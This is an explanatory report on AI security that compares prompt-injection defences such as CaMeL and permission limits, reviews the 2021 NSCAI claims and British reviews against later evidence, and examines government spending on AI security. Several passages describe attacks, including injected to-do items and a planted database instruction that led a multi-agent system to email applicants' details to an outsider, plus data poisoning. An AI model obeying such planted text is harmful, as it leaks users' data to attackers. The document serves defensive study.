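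Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o mini, they succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when the user had specified everything, such as a new postal address to record, and 54.2 percent of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. An injection on such a list only has to look like one more task. OpenAI advises its users to avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed.

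Ma and colleagues' results confirm the 2025 study's conclusion about filters. They also show that defences that restrict an agent's actions, a kind the 2025 study did not test, mostly worked. Attacks on Progent, which limits the tools an agent may call, succeeded 7.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o mini, compared with 52.4 percent with no defence. Some of the team also designed ROPE, another of the defences that did well, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

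Even adaptive tests can miss whole types of attack. Chang and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft's Security Response Center, sorted attacks by nine properties, such as whether the text is hidden and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. They found that nine benchmarks together left 13 percent of the possible pairs of properties untested. When they altered 40 AgentDojo cases to fill such gaps, they found successful attacks that the original cases had not revealed.

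### Confirmation and permissions

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to make it ask the user for approval. OpenAI's browser agent requests confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This works only while the user pays attention. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) warns that people who see constant requests start saying yes to everything, and notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jetlagged. Even a careful user may not have enough information to decide, because an approval screen may not show the hidden text that prompted the action.

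Limits on an agent's permissions apply whether or not anyone is monitoring it. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes an AgentDojo test in which an agent could pay only six listed bank accounts. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 4.3 to 0.5 percent, and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed fell from 86.6 to 79.7 percent. The list blocked a genuine payment to a new landlord. The three attacks that still succeeded changed the user's password, which a list of payees cannot prevent. A stricter defence, which hides tools that a task does not seem to need, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 25 percent of its tasks.

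*Bounded Agents* (2026) combined permission limits with human approval for some blocked actions, and measured a drop of 8.6 percentage points in the share of tasks completed. The approvals were simulated, and a real person might get tired or make mistakes. Permission limits also don't stop an attacker from misusing actions the agent is supposed to take. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, injected text can still make it send out private data in a plausible message.

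### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL is designed to close that gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

A first model, called the privileged model, reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. Because the model writes the program before anything opens the email, text in the email can't add a step.

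A special interpreter then runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. An injection might trick this model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's, but the model has no tools, so it cannot send anything itself. The interpreter also labels the address as untrusted because it came from the email.

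Before the program sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address belongs to someone the user already trusts, the reminder is sent; otherwise, the assistant asks the user. In 2023, Willison had proposed a design with the same two models, but it had no labels or policies, so it would have sent the reminder to a swapped address.

CaMeL does not make the quarantined model harder to fool, so a hostile email can still produce a false summary or affect which of the planned steps the program takes. Somebody also has to write and update the policies, and the user is asked about every address they don't cover. The CaMeL paper describes prompt injection as "not fully solved".

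### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces a model's usefulness vary a good deal. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks. The research team included one of CaMeL's designers. Three other measurements come from papers that present rival designs: *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* (2026).

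| Measured in | Test | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Industrial tasks, five models, no data policies | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without it; 13.4 fewer for the two strongest models | 0.2% in a separate test, against 12.9% without CaMeL |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | AgentDojo banking tasks, GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5%, about half the rate with policies off | None |
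| *SecureClaw* | All of AgentDojo | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| *Agent-Sentry* | AgentDojo and a related benchmark | 31% | 0.7% |

The teams agree about CaMeL's security but differ about how much it reduces performance. Part of the difference comes from the set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the data policies, which block some legitimate actions, and gave the models full descriptions of what each tool returns, so their figure is closer to a minimum than to what a company with strict policies would lose. Researchers who run a competitor's system, however, have little reason to tune it, so their figures may overstate the loss. CaMeL is also slow. *Agent-Sentry* reports that it takes 26.6 seconds per task, compared with 4.3 for its own design.

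Most of the task failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the privileged model has to commit to a plan before it has seen the data, so it cannot add a step that the task turns out to need. An open-ended to-do list is hard for CaMeL, and risky for other agents, because the user wants the agent's actions to depend on outside text. Stronger models lose less performance because they write programs that cover more possibilities.

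CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent copied a summary from the database into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. When the team made the agents pass data separately from instructions, no attack in their tests succeeded, but usefulness fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, and *The LLMbda Calculus* reports cases in which CaMeL's interpreter tracked them incorrectly.

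### Can prompt injection be solved?

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is a good chance programmers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. Training, filters and markings all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that language models don't have. David C concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

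Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering, in which criminals manipulate people. The company aims to find attacks before criminals do and make them increasingly hard to carry out. In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) added that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so spotting malicious strings isn't enough.

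The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams because the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. Companies can train people to recognise scams, but only the developer can fix a flaw in its model. The article concludes that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until there is a technical fix.

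Security engineers reply that an agent can be safe enough even if its model is not. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper in which 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft recommend building agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks, which limits what a successful injection can do. David C gives similar advice and cites CaMeL. He also passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant would lose access to the user's private files while reading a stranger's email.

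Damianakis and Psounis report that researchers now broadly agree that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. The remaining dispute is over how much risk is acceptable in an agent that can do almost anything. Willison argues that stopping 99 percent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1 percent. OpenAI is betting that a low rate of successful attacks, combined with confirmations and monitoring, will be good enough, as it is for email fraud.

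The evidence favours the engineers on narrow agents. A system that can pay only six accounts will not pay a seventh, whatever its model outputs. Nobody has shown a design for a general browser agent that keeps both this guarantee and most of the agent's usefulness. Users of these agents therefore depend on the model's own resistance to attack, which improved greatly during 2026 but is not guaranteed. The claim that the problem will never go away is less well supported, because it rests on how current models read text, and a future model might have a separate channel for data.

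### What needs research and what needs doing

Funding research would not by itself put known defences into use, and SQL injection shows how long that can take. David C recounts that these attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when few websites had dealt with the risk, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears the same pattern as companies add language models to most of their software.

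Much of the protection described here needs no new research. Developers can keep passwords out of prompts, give each agent only the tools its job requires, restrict where it can send data, and log its actions so that someone notices repeated failed attempts. Ordinary security would also have helped in the worst incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Cline, where a publishing credential still worked after the developers had removed the flaw that exposed it. These measures require engineers' time, training, and products that are safe by default, and more studies of jailbreaks would do little to speed up their adoption.

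Research is needed where existing methods fail or cost too much. Nobody knows how to build a capable model that reliably separates instructions from data. Designs like CaMeL need to fail at fewer tasks, work across several agents, and come with security policies so that ordinary users don't have to write them. Better testing also needs research, because skilled human attackers are expensive and a benchmark becomes less useful once developers have trained against it. Funders could start by requiring adaptive attacks in any evaluation they pay for, preferably by people who did not design the defence.

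## What did official reviews conclude, and did later evidence bear them out?

The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Its 15 members included current and former leaders of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to *AI Security*, an excerpt from Kumar and Anderson's 2023 book. The commission's 756-page final report, published in March 2021, has a short passage on attacks on AI systems themselves in its first chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*.

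The commission said that attacks "are happening and already impacting commercial ML [machine learning] systems". It said companies and researchers had documented evasion, data poisoning, model replication and the use of ordinary software flaws. It also said that, with rare exceptions, AI developers had treated protection as an afterthought, and it cited a recent survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their systems. It called investment in research inadequate, citing an estimate that less than 1 percent of AI research funding went to security.

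Apart from that estimate, the footnotes lead to a Microsoft blog post, a catalogue of case studies that Microsoft and MITRE started, and an interview study by eight Microsoft employees. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar co-wrote the blog post and the interview study, and the blog post also announced the catalogue and reported the results of the interviews. The three footnotes are therefore close to a single source, though few companies were better placed than Microsoft to see attacks on machine learning in 2020.

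### The blog post and the catalogue

The claim that attacks were already happening rests on Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The company reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years. It gave no count, no starting figure and no definition of an attack, so a rise from two attacks to six would fit the description.

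The rest of the post offers little evidence of whether attacks are common. It mentions the first CVE number for a machine-learning component in a commercial product, which is evidence of a flaw but not of an attack. It also quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that, through 2022, 30 percent of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples. Because the total number of attacks is unknown, that percentage doesn't show whether they are common.

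The commission took its list of attack types from the catalogue. *Case Studies Page* explains that the editors chose cases to illustrate a range of attacks, namely "evasion, poisoning, model replication and exploiting traditional software flaws". The commission lists the same four types in the same order, so its list reflects what the editors wanted to illustrate and does not show which types were common.

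According to its footnote, the commission last consulted the catalogue on January 10, 2021, when the catalogue already had all 11 of its early cases.

| Case | Type of attack | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | Poisoning | Twitter users |
| VirusTotal, a site for sharing malware samples | Poisoning | Unknown |
| Face-recognition check fed by a fake camera | Evasion | Fraudsters |
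| Proofpoint's email filter | Replication, then evasion | Researchers |
| Google, Bing and Systran translation services | Replication, then evasion | Researchers |
| Cylance's malware detector | Evasion | Researchers |
| GPT-2, an OpenAI language model | Replication | Researchers |
| Clearview AI's code server | Ordinary software flaw | A security researcher |
| An internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Evasion | Microsoft's red team |
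| A Microsoft product for running AI on local devices | Evasion | Microsoft's red team |
| A commercial face-identification service | Evasion | MITRE's red team |

Researchers or red teams carried out eight of the 11 cases. The GPT-2 case hardly counts as an attack, because researchers rebuilt the model from OpenAI's public descriptions before the company had released the full version, without needing access to its systems. In the more serious translation case, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an imitation of the commercial services on their own output and used it to design inputs that made the Google and Systran websites change chosen words, produce vulgar text or drop sentences.

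That leaves three cases, one of them uncertain, in which the attacker was not a researcher or a tester. Someone took a sample from a common ransomware family, used a tool to generate many variants, and uploaded them to VirusTotal in a short time. Several security vendors began to classify the files as ransomware, although most of them would not run. Staff at the security company McAfee noticed the pattern, but the entry doesn't identify the uploader or suggest a motive.

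MITRE later connected the fake-camera case to losses of over $77 million in Shanghai. The entry from the winter of 2020–21 described only the method. The attackers bought cheap phones, stolen identities and photographs of faces, then turned the photographs into videos of people blinking. The entry gave no date, place or amount lost. Tay was therefore the only case available to the commission with a public account of harm to a named product. No case involved an attacker replicating a model or exploiting an ordinary software flaw.

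### Twenty-eight organisations

The figure of three in 28 comes from Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. At each of 28 organisations, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who in some cases were the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten were cybersecurity companies, and others worked in healthcare, government, banking and consulting. All had relatively mature machine-learning projects.

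The interviewers asked how each organisation secured its models, whether it had the tools to do so, and which of 11 attacks would hurt it most. Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. Kumar and colleagues elsewhere report that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools, which counts those three bodies as unprepared. The commission's sentence is accurate as a count of organisations that said yes, but three of 25 (12 percent) is a fairer fraction than three of 28 (11 percent).

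The size of the sample matters more. If the 25 had been a random sample, three positive answers would be compatible with a true share of about 3 to 31 percent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random. It included no startups, few organisations outside the United States and Europe, and a large proportion in security-sensitive fields. Organisations in such fields are probably better prepared than average, which makes the low figure more worrying. The paper also shows signs of haste, as its tables of organisation types and most-feared attacks each add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack.

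In the interviews, every organisation said the security of its AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five had a working knowledge of the attacks. One analyst was more worried about phishing and ordinary malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many security analysts wrongly assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits from companies like Google and Facebook were already hardened against such attacks. Organisations that rented models from a cloud provider expected the provider to handle security.

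Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, and several people mentioned Tay. Six named model theft. Nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies, although both were on the list. The 2026 tampering with the LiteLLM package was an attack of this kind.

### How good was the evidence in 2021?

The commission was right that attackers were targeting commercial AI systems, and there was better evidence for this than it cited. Attackers had already sent millions of emails to try to skew Gmail's spam filter, and ID.me caught more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020.

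Much of the activity was also more ordinary than the word "adversarial" suggests. Kumar and Anderson describe job applicants who hid extra keywords in white text on their CVs, and a Facebook group that wrote "Moo juice" for the drug ivermectin so that moderation software would not recognise it. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, Anderson pointed to people getting around spam filters and content moderation as proof that attacks were "already here". He added that a company using machine learning was exposed even if the threat did not yet exist in its field, which is much more careful than the commission's wording.

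The commission's evidence was a blog post without numbers and three cases, one of unknown motive. This is enough to show that incidents have happened, but not that they are frequent or costly. The passage opens by saying that the country was "on the front edge of this phenomenon", which is a reasonable reading of the sources, but people tend to leave out that qualification when they quote the passage.

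Kumar and Anderson quote the stronger sentence twice, and say that the commission wrote it "unequivocally". Kumar helped write the Microsoft blog post behind that sentence, so the quotation adds a government's authority but no independent support. The two list five scenarios to illustrate the threat, such as a machine that pays out $100 on a cheque that appears to be for $900. Researchers, in some cases Kumar and Anderson themselves, have demonstrated all five on commercial models or something close to them.

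Microsoft later took a calmer view. In January 2023, it told customers in *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions* that attacks on machine learning were "not common today", though likely to become more so. This doesn't contradict the 2020 post outright, because attacks can be uncommon and still be more common than readers think, but it would have surprised anyone who had read only the commission's report.

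### What practitioners reported afterwards

The most direct test of the commission's main claim is to ask the people who run these systems whether anyone has attacked them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners, mostly in the United States and Europe, for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Twenty-four (17.3 percent) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems or workflows at least once.

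Only five of the 24, or 3.6 percent of the sample, described something like an attack on a model. Nine replies were empty or too vague to classify, six described data breaches with no clear connection to machine learning, and four described ordinary security problems, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Two of those five cases concerned self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this deliberately. The other three were an unexplained case of models "being retrained to provide false outputs", one of job seekers gaming a recruitment system, and one of workers who feared for their jobs and sabotaged the data they had been hired to label. On a strict reading, about 2 percent of respondents described a deliberate attack on machine learning. The labellers' sabotage was data poisoning by insiders with an obvious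 motive and no technical skill.

These numbers could be too low, because respondents can report only the attacks they noticed, and an engineer may not hear about everything the security team finds. The numbers could also be too high for industry as a whole, because people who have had trouble may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Either way, the survey does not suggest that by 2022 attacks on models were a routine problem for most companies that used them.

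The researchers also asked an open question about the most pressing security challenges before mentioning any particular attack. Respondents named attacks specific to machine learning 21 times, ordinary security problems 35 times and various worries about data 52 times. The questionnaire later described an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the finished model. Respondents rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still expressed high concern, so the level of concern people report is a poor measure of the danger they face.

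A second survey examined instead what an outsider could do. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners about who could access their data, models and outputs. They compared the answers with the access an attacker would need for six well-studied types of attack. Each type was possible against at least one respondent, but the share of respondents exposed varied widely between types.

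About 35 percent of respondents gave outsiders enough access to attempt evasion without inside knowledge of the model, and a similar share gave enough access to copy the model through its answers. Only 4.1 percent were open to evasion by an attacker who had the model itself, and 6.6 percent said outsiders could reach their training data. A quarter gave outsiders no access at all. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why earlier studies found so few incidents.

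The survey also found that academic research tends to overstate what attackers can do. Most of the poisoning papers it considered assume that an attacker can alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data. Respondents rarely took that share of their data from public sources. They usually took either a large part or none.

Two things have weakened that reassurance since 2023. In 2025 experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison a language model regardless of its size, so an attacker may not need a large share of the data. And 48.1 percent of the survey's respondents fine-tuned models they had obtained from someone else, so a poisoned model could reach them even if an attacker couldn't tamper with their own data. The survey also left out people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so it covers companies that build models but misses most of those that now buy an assistant and connect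 it to their email.

### Are companies better prepared now?

No later survey repeats the 2020 interviews closely enough to show a trend. The best figures come from the *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A research company telephoned 350 businesses for the department in January and February 2024. Of the 239 using AI, 40 percent said they had security practices specifically for it, 47 percent said they had none, and 13 percent did not know.

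The 40 percent in the British survey is not directly comparable with the 12 percent in the 2020 study because the questions were different. The question in the 2020 study was whether organisations secured their models and had the right tools, while the question in the British survey was whether they had any specific practice at all. Among businesses that had or planned such practices, 29 percent could not say what they were or would be. The most common answer, from 27 percent, was "firewalls for AI", which could cover many different measures. Another 19 percent said they made sure personal data did not go to third parties, which is sensible but does not protect against evasion or poisoning.

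Only 31 percent of businesses that bought AI products off the shelf had specific security practices, compared with 63 percent of those that paid someone to develop a system for them, although there were only 35 businesses in the second group. When asked what security features AI companies should build into their products, 39 percent of the whole sample said they expected none and 33 percent were unsure. In 2020 customers had assumed that the provider was taking care of security, but four years later many did not seem to have considered the question.

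The survey's callers reached a definite outcome with 2,193 businesses, and 16 percent of those took part. Larger companies are over-represented, and DSIT warns that the results do not represent British business in general. The participants also seem to have been unusually careful about ordinary security. A third had hired people to test their defences by trying to break in, compared with 11 percent in the government's main survey of cyber security. British businesses as a whole are therefore probably less prepared than those surveyed.

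Other evidence supports the commission's description of protection as an afterthought. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites research by Boenisch and colleagues, which found that practitioners had low awareness of these threats because their employers put working features first. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more protective measures in place if they had already experienced a circumvention or expected to become a target. Companies may be waiting for an incident before they act, or the better-protected ones may notice more incidents. In the 2025 study of 264 AI vendors, more than a third had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

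The description no longer fits the leading developers. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing how often attacks succeeded against their new models, sponsoring contests to break them, and training them against automated attackers. The gap is now widest at companies that buy these products and connect them to their own data.

### What the commission got right and wrong

| Claim in 2021 | Evidence cited at the time | Later evidence | Verdict |
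|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks already affect commercial systems | Microsoft's uncounted "notable increase" | About 2 to 4 percent of practitioners described one in 2022; large frauds and copying campaigns by 2026 | True, but stated more strongly than its source allowed |
| Attackers use evasion | Six demonstrations and one fraud | Over $77 million in losses linked to the same fraud; mass attempts on identity checks | Borne out |
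| Attackers use data poisoning | Tay and VirusTotal | Sabotage by data labellers; strong laboratory results; no known case of serious harm from a poisoned commercial language model | Possible, but rarer than companies feared |
| Attackers replicate models | Researchers' work only | Anthropic's allegations of copying on a scale of tens of millions of exchanges | Borne out, well after the claim |
| Attackers use ordinary software flaws | One exposed code server | The LiteLLM compromise and stolen access keys | Borne out, probably with the most victims |
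| Protection is an afterthought | Interviews with 28 organisations | 47 percent of British AI users had no specific practices in 2024 | Right about most users; less so now about leading developers |
| Three of 28 organisations have the right tools | The same interviews | No comparable survey | Correct count, weak statistic |

The commission's conclusions held up best where it had the least evidence. In January 2021 it could cite no hostile case of model replication, only academic work and one rebuilt language model. Five years later, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Later evidence also supported the commission's concern about ordinary software flaws. According to the Clearview entry, the researcher used no machine-learning techniques, and any effort to secure AI has to begin with basic security.

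Less poisoning has happened than the commission's sources led readers to expect. The passage says that even small manipulations of data can have consequential effects, and laboratory experiments in 2025 supported this. Companies feared poisoning more than any other attack in 2020. But real cases since then have mostly been crude, like the labellers', and it is hard to get chosen text into a particular company's training data, which has so far protected the large models better than the theory would suggest.

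The largest omission is prompt injection. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) traces research on direct attacks of this kind to 2022 and on indirect ones to 2023, so the commission had no name for it and no literature to cite. In early 2021 companies also sold few products on which it would have worked, and no assistants that read a stranger's email and then acted with the user's permissions. The commission did warn that AI would be open to attack wherever it "augments action", which covers agents, but the warning was too general to guide the design of a defence.

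Its list of four types also did not predict later attacks well. A defender preparing in 2021 for evasion, poisoning, replication and software flaws would have focused on photographs, training sets, query limits and servers. None of the four types closely fits an attack in which a model follows instructions planted in text it reads during normal use, with no software bug involved. Reports of such attacks have since become routine. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites Microsoft's Security Response Center as ranking indirect prompt injection among the most prevalent techniques in real incidents. As in 2020, the claim comes from Microsoft without a figure. It is also unclear how many of those incidents were criminal attacks and how many were researchers' reports.

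### The British reviews of 2024

The UK government moved more slowly and commissioned research before reaching a conclusion. Besides the telephone survey, DSIT paid for a literature review and a risk assessment.

Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast carried out the literature review, *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*. They started with about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 415 in detail, including 323 academic papers. Sixty percent of the academic papers assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the model, and a quarter assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. Most papers dealt only with image recognition, where attacks are simple to generate, and results from images don't carry over to other uses.

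The reviewers also found no evaluation of a defence "in the wild" and no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic solutions. Some methods guarantee mathematically that small changes to an input cannot fool the model, but they reduce accuracy on normal inputs and take several orders of magnitude longer to train, even for small models. Confidence in methods without such a guarantee depends entirely on how rigorously they were tested.

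The re-test of 12 published defences against adaptive attackers in October 2025 confirmed that last warning. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues had identified the problem a year and a half earlier, working only from the published papers.

However, the review was out of date on prompt injection. Its listed search terms for academic papers include "poisoning attacks", "membership inference", "gradient masking" and "homomorphic encryption", but not "prompt injection" or "jailbreak". Broad terms such as "AI" and "security" could have brought in some papers on the subject, but none of the review's categories for academic work covers it either. By the time the review appeared, ChatGPT was the AI product that British businesses in the telephone survey named most often.

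The reviewers' method is part of the reason. They drew on leading conferences and journals and stopped at the end of 2023, when research on indirect prompt injection was less than a year old. Much of the early work on a new attack appears in blog posts and preprints, so selecting for quality in this way excludes most new work along with weak papers.

The accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University produced DSIT's risk assessment, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024). They mapped vulnerabilities at each stage in the life of an AI system and judged how someone might exploit them and with what effect. They drew on two further literature reviews, one of academic papers and one of government and industry reports, and on interviews with clients and experts. Unlike the NSCAI's passage, the assessment separated weaknesses specific to AI from ordinary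 software vulnerabilities. Such an assessment helps in deciding what to protect, but it has the same limits as the literature it draws on. If most of that literature comes from the laboratory, the assessment can't show how often attacks occur.

The only direct measure of harm in the British research comes from a telephone survey, which asked businesses that had outsourced the development of their AI whether it had led to a breach. Only 35 businesses were in this group. Four percent, or one or two businesses, said yes, and a further 11 percent, or about four, had found a vulnerability without suffering a breach. It is unclear whether the breaches involved the model or just the software around it.

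In the government's response to a public consultation that ran from May to August 2024, DSIT wrote that its evidence showed "clear risks to AI security" that had to be addressed. The evidence was good enough to establish risks, though that is easier than establishing a pattern of attacks. Researchers had by then broken many kinds of AI system, most businesses that used AI had no firm plan for securing it, and no defence had been shown to work outside a laboratory.

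### Ahead of the evidence or behind it?

Official assessments have claimed more attacks than the evidence supported, and have been slow to recognize which kinds to expect. The NSCAI described attacks as an existing problem on the basis of one company's impression. For at least two years afterwards, the available surveys and Microsoft's own advice to customers suggested that attacks were rarer than that. Documented cases have since borne out the claim, mainly in 2025 and 2026, and mainly through copying, prompt injection and compromised suppliers. By about May 2025 MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies into its catalogue, according to the security company Trend Micro, up from 11 at the start of 2021. MITRE selects its cases, so the total does not measure how often attacks happen, but a large number of well-documented attacks would probably have produced a longer list.

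The NSCAI turned out to be right, but it had presented a forecast as a report of current events. This made it hard to check later whether matters were getting worse, because there was no earlier figure to compare with. A forecast that AI would attract more attackers as more companies came to depend on it would have been equally correct and better supported.

Reviews lag behind new kinds of attack for a different reason. Reviewers have to rely on what others have already published and categorized, and AI products change faster than the categories. Prompt injection was generally recognized in official guidance only about two years after the first papers on it. The British survey is similarly behind. Its questions cover general AI security practices, but not whether a system reads text from strangers or can act on it, which has become one of the most useful things for a business to know when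 judging its risk.

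## How much do governments spend on securing AI?

The NSCAI cited an estimate that less than 1 percent of AI research funding goes to security. The estimate began as a remark at a conference in 2019. Policy documents have repeated it since, but nobody has published a calculation to support it.

### Where the 1 percent figure came from

At the Intelligence and National Security Summit on September 4, 2019, Jason Matheny said that less than 1 percent of AI research and development funding was going to security, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET (2019). Matheny had directed IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He called many current AI techniques "sort of innocent" because their developers had not had intelligent adversaries in mind, and warned that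 adding protection years later could cost billions of dollars.

The reporter, Nathan Strout, paraphrased Matheny, and the article gives no year, country or method for the figure. Matheny may have meant federal money or all spending on AI research, including by companies, which would be a much larger total. It is also unclear what he counted as security. He discussed adversarial examples, backdoors planted during training, and attacks that reconstruct training data from a finished model. Counting only work on those three would give a smaller share than also counting the protection of servers and accounts.

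The footnote in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's report reads only "it has been estimated" and cites an article by Strout on CSET's website dated September 10, 2019. Readers of the footnote could not have known that the estimate came from Matheny, who was a member of the commission when he made it and ran the think tank that published it. His estimate was a guess, though he was well placed to make an informed one because he had run an agency that paid for such research.

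CSET used the figure again in March 2022, when it advised the White House on federal research strategy. Its *RFI Response* (2022) refers to "some estimates" that less than 1 percent of AI research is dedicated to security topics. The figure now described research instead of funding, and its source was now a CSET study by Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of clusters of papers in three areas of AI safety. A share of papers can differ a lot from a share of money, because a university team with a few graphics cards can write a paper on fooling image classifiers, while a company can spend many millions of dollars training one large model and publish no paper.

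CSET also noted that this small field focused on idealised attacks, so an even smaller share of research dealt with attacks that companies were likely to face.

A later count of papers, published by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory in 2024, put AI safety at about 2 percent of AI research from 2017 to 2022. Its definition of AI safety covered much more than resistance to attack, so the result is consistent with a security share below 1 percent but does not confirm it.

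No comparable count of spending exists, but a rough check is possible for the US government. SCSP (2024), a think tank founded by the NSCAI's former chair, put federal spending on AI research and development at roughly $3 billion a year, 1 percent of which is $30 million. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the total, and not all of it goes to security. The AI research budget of its parent agency, NIST, was $56 million in fiscal 2026, or almost 2 percent, but much of that pays for other work. If military and university research is included, the share could be above or below 1 percent.

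### Why no country has a total

Governments set budgets by agency and programme, and security is usually one of several aims within a programme. A university grant for "robust" computer vision might pay for research on images obscured by fog, on stickers that attackers use to fool the system, or on both. Someone would have to read the project descriptions to work out the share for security, and would still have to decide how to divide a researcher's salary between security and other work.

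SCSP had trouble adding up even total federal spending on AI research, because it found no standardised, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress had authorised and provided. Over 200 AI research programmes and 40 testbeds are spread across departments, and Congress often funds the government by temporarily extending the previous year's budget, which makes the money harder to track.

Some of the spending is also secret. The US National Security Agency set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect American AI systems from foreign theft and attack, and has since published guidance on deploying AI securely. The agency's budget is classified, so the centre's cost is not public. Other countries' intelligence agencies do similar work under the same secrecy.

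Inconsistent labels also make this spending hard to measure. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so adding up budgets by name would show a sudden rise in British spending on "AI security" from the renaming alone. The label also often covers the use of AI to defend networks. In 2023, for example, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million institute called ACTION, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, which develops AI agents to defend computer networks.

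AI security spending is hard to isolate even within one agency. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56.0 million for AI in fiscal 2026 and $88.0 million for cybersecurity and privacy. The agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning could reasonably belong under either heading. Counting only the AI line could miss work on AI security, and counting both would include much work on ordinary software.

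### The $10 million centre

CAISI is the easiest American body to track because Congress names it in budget documents. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the explanatory statement with the budget law set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of that was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Most of the $55 million went to other parts of NIST, though it can be mistaken for CAISI's budget.

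The centre had received the same $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its funding stayed flat while developers released several generations of models for it to test.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher figure for 2026, about $15 million, because it includes $5 million from a loan. The loan totals $10 million over two years and comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government computer projects. A loan is a less secure basis for hiring than a yearly budget.

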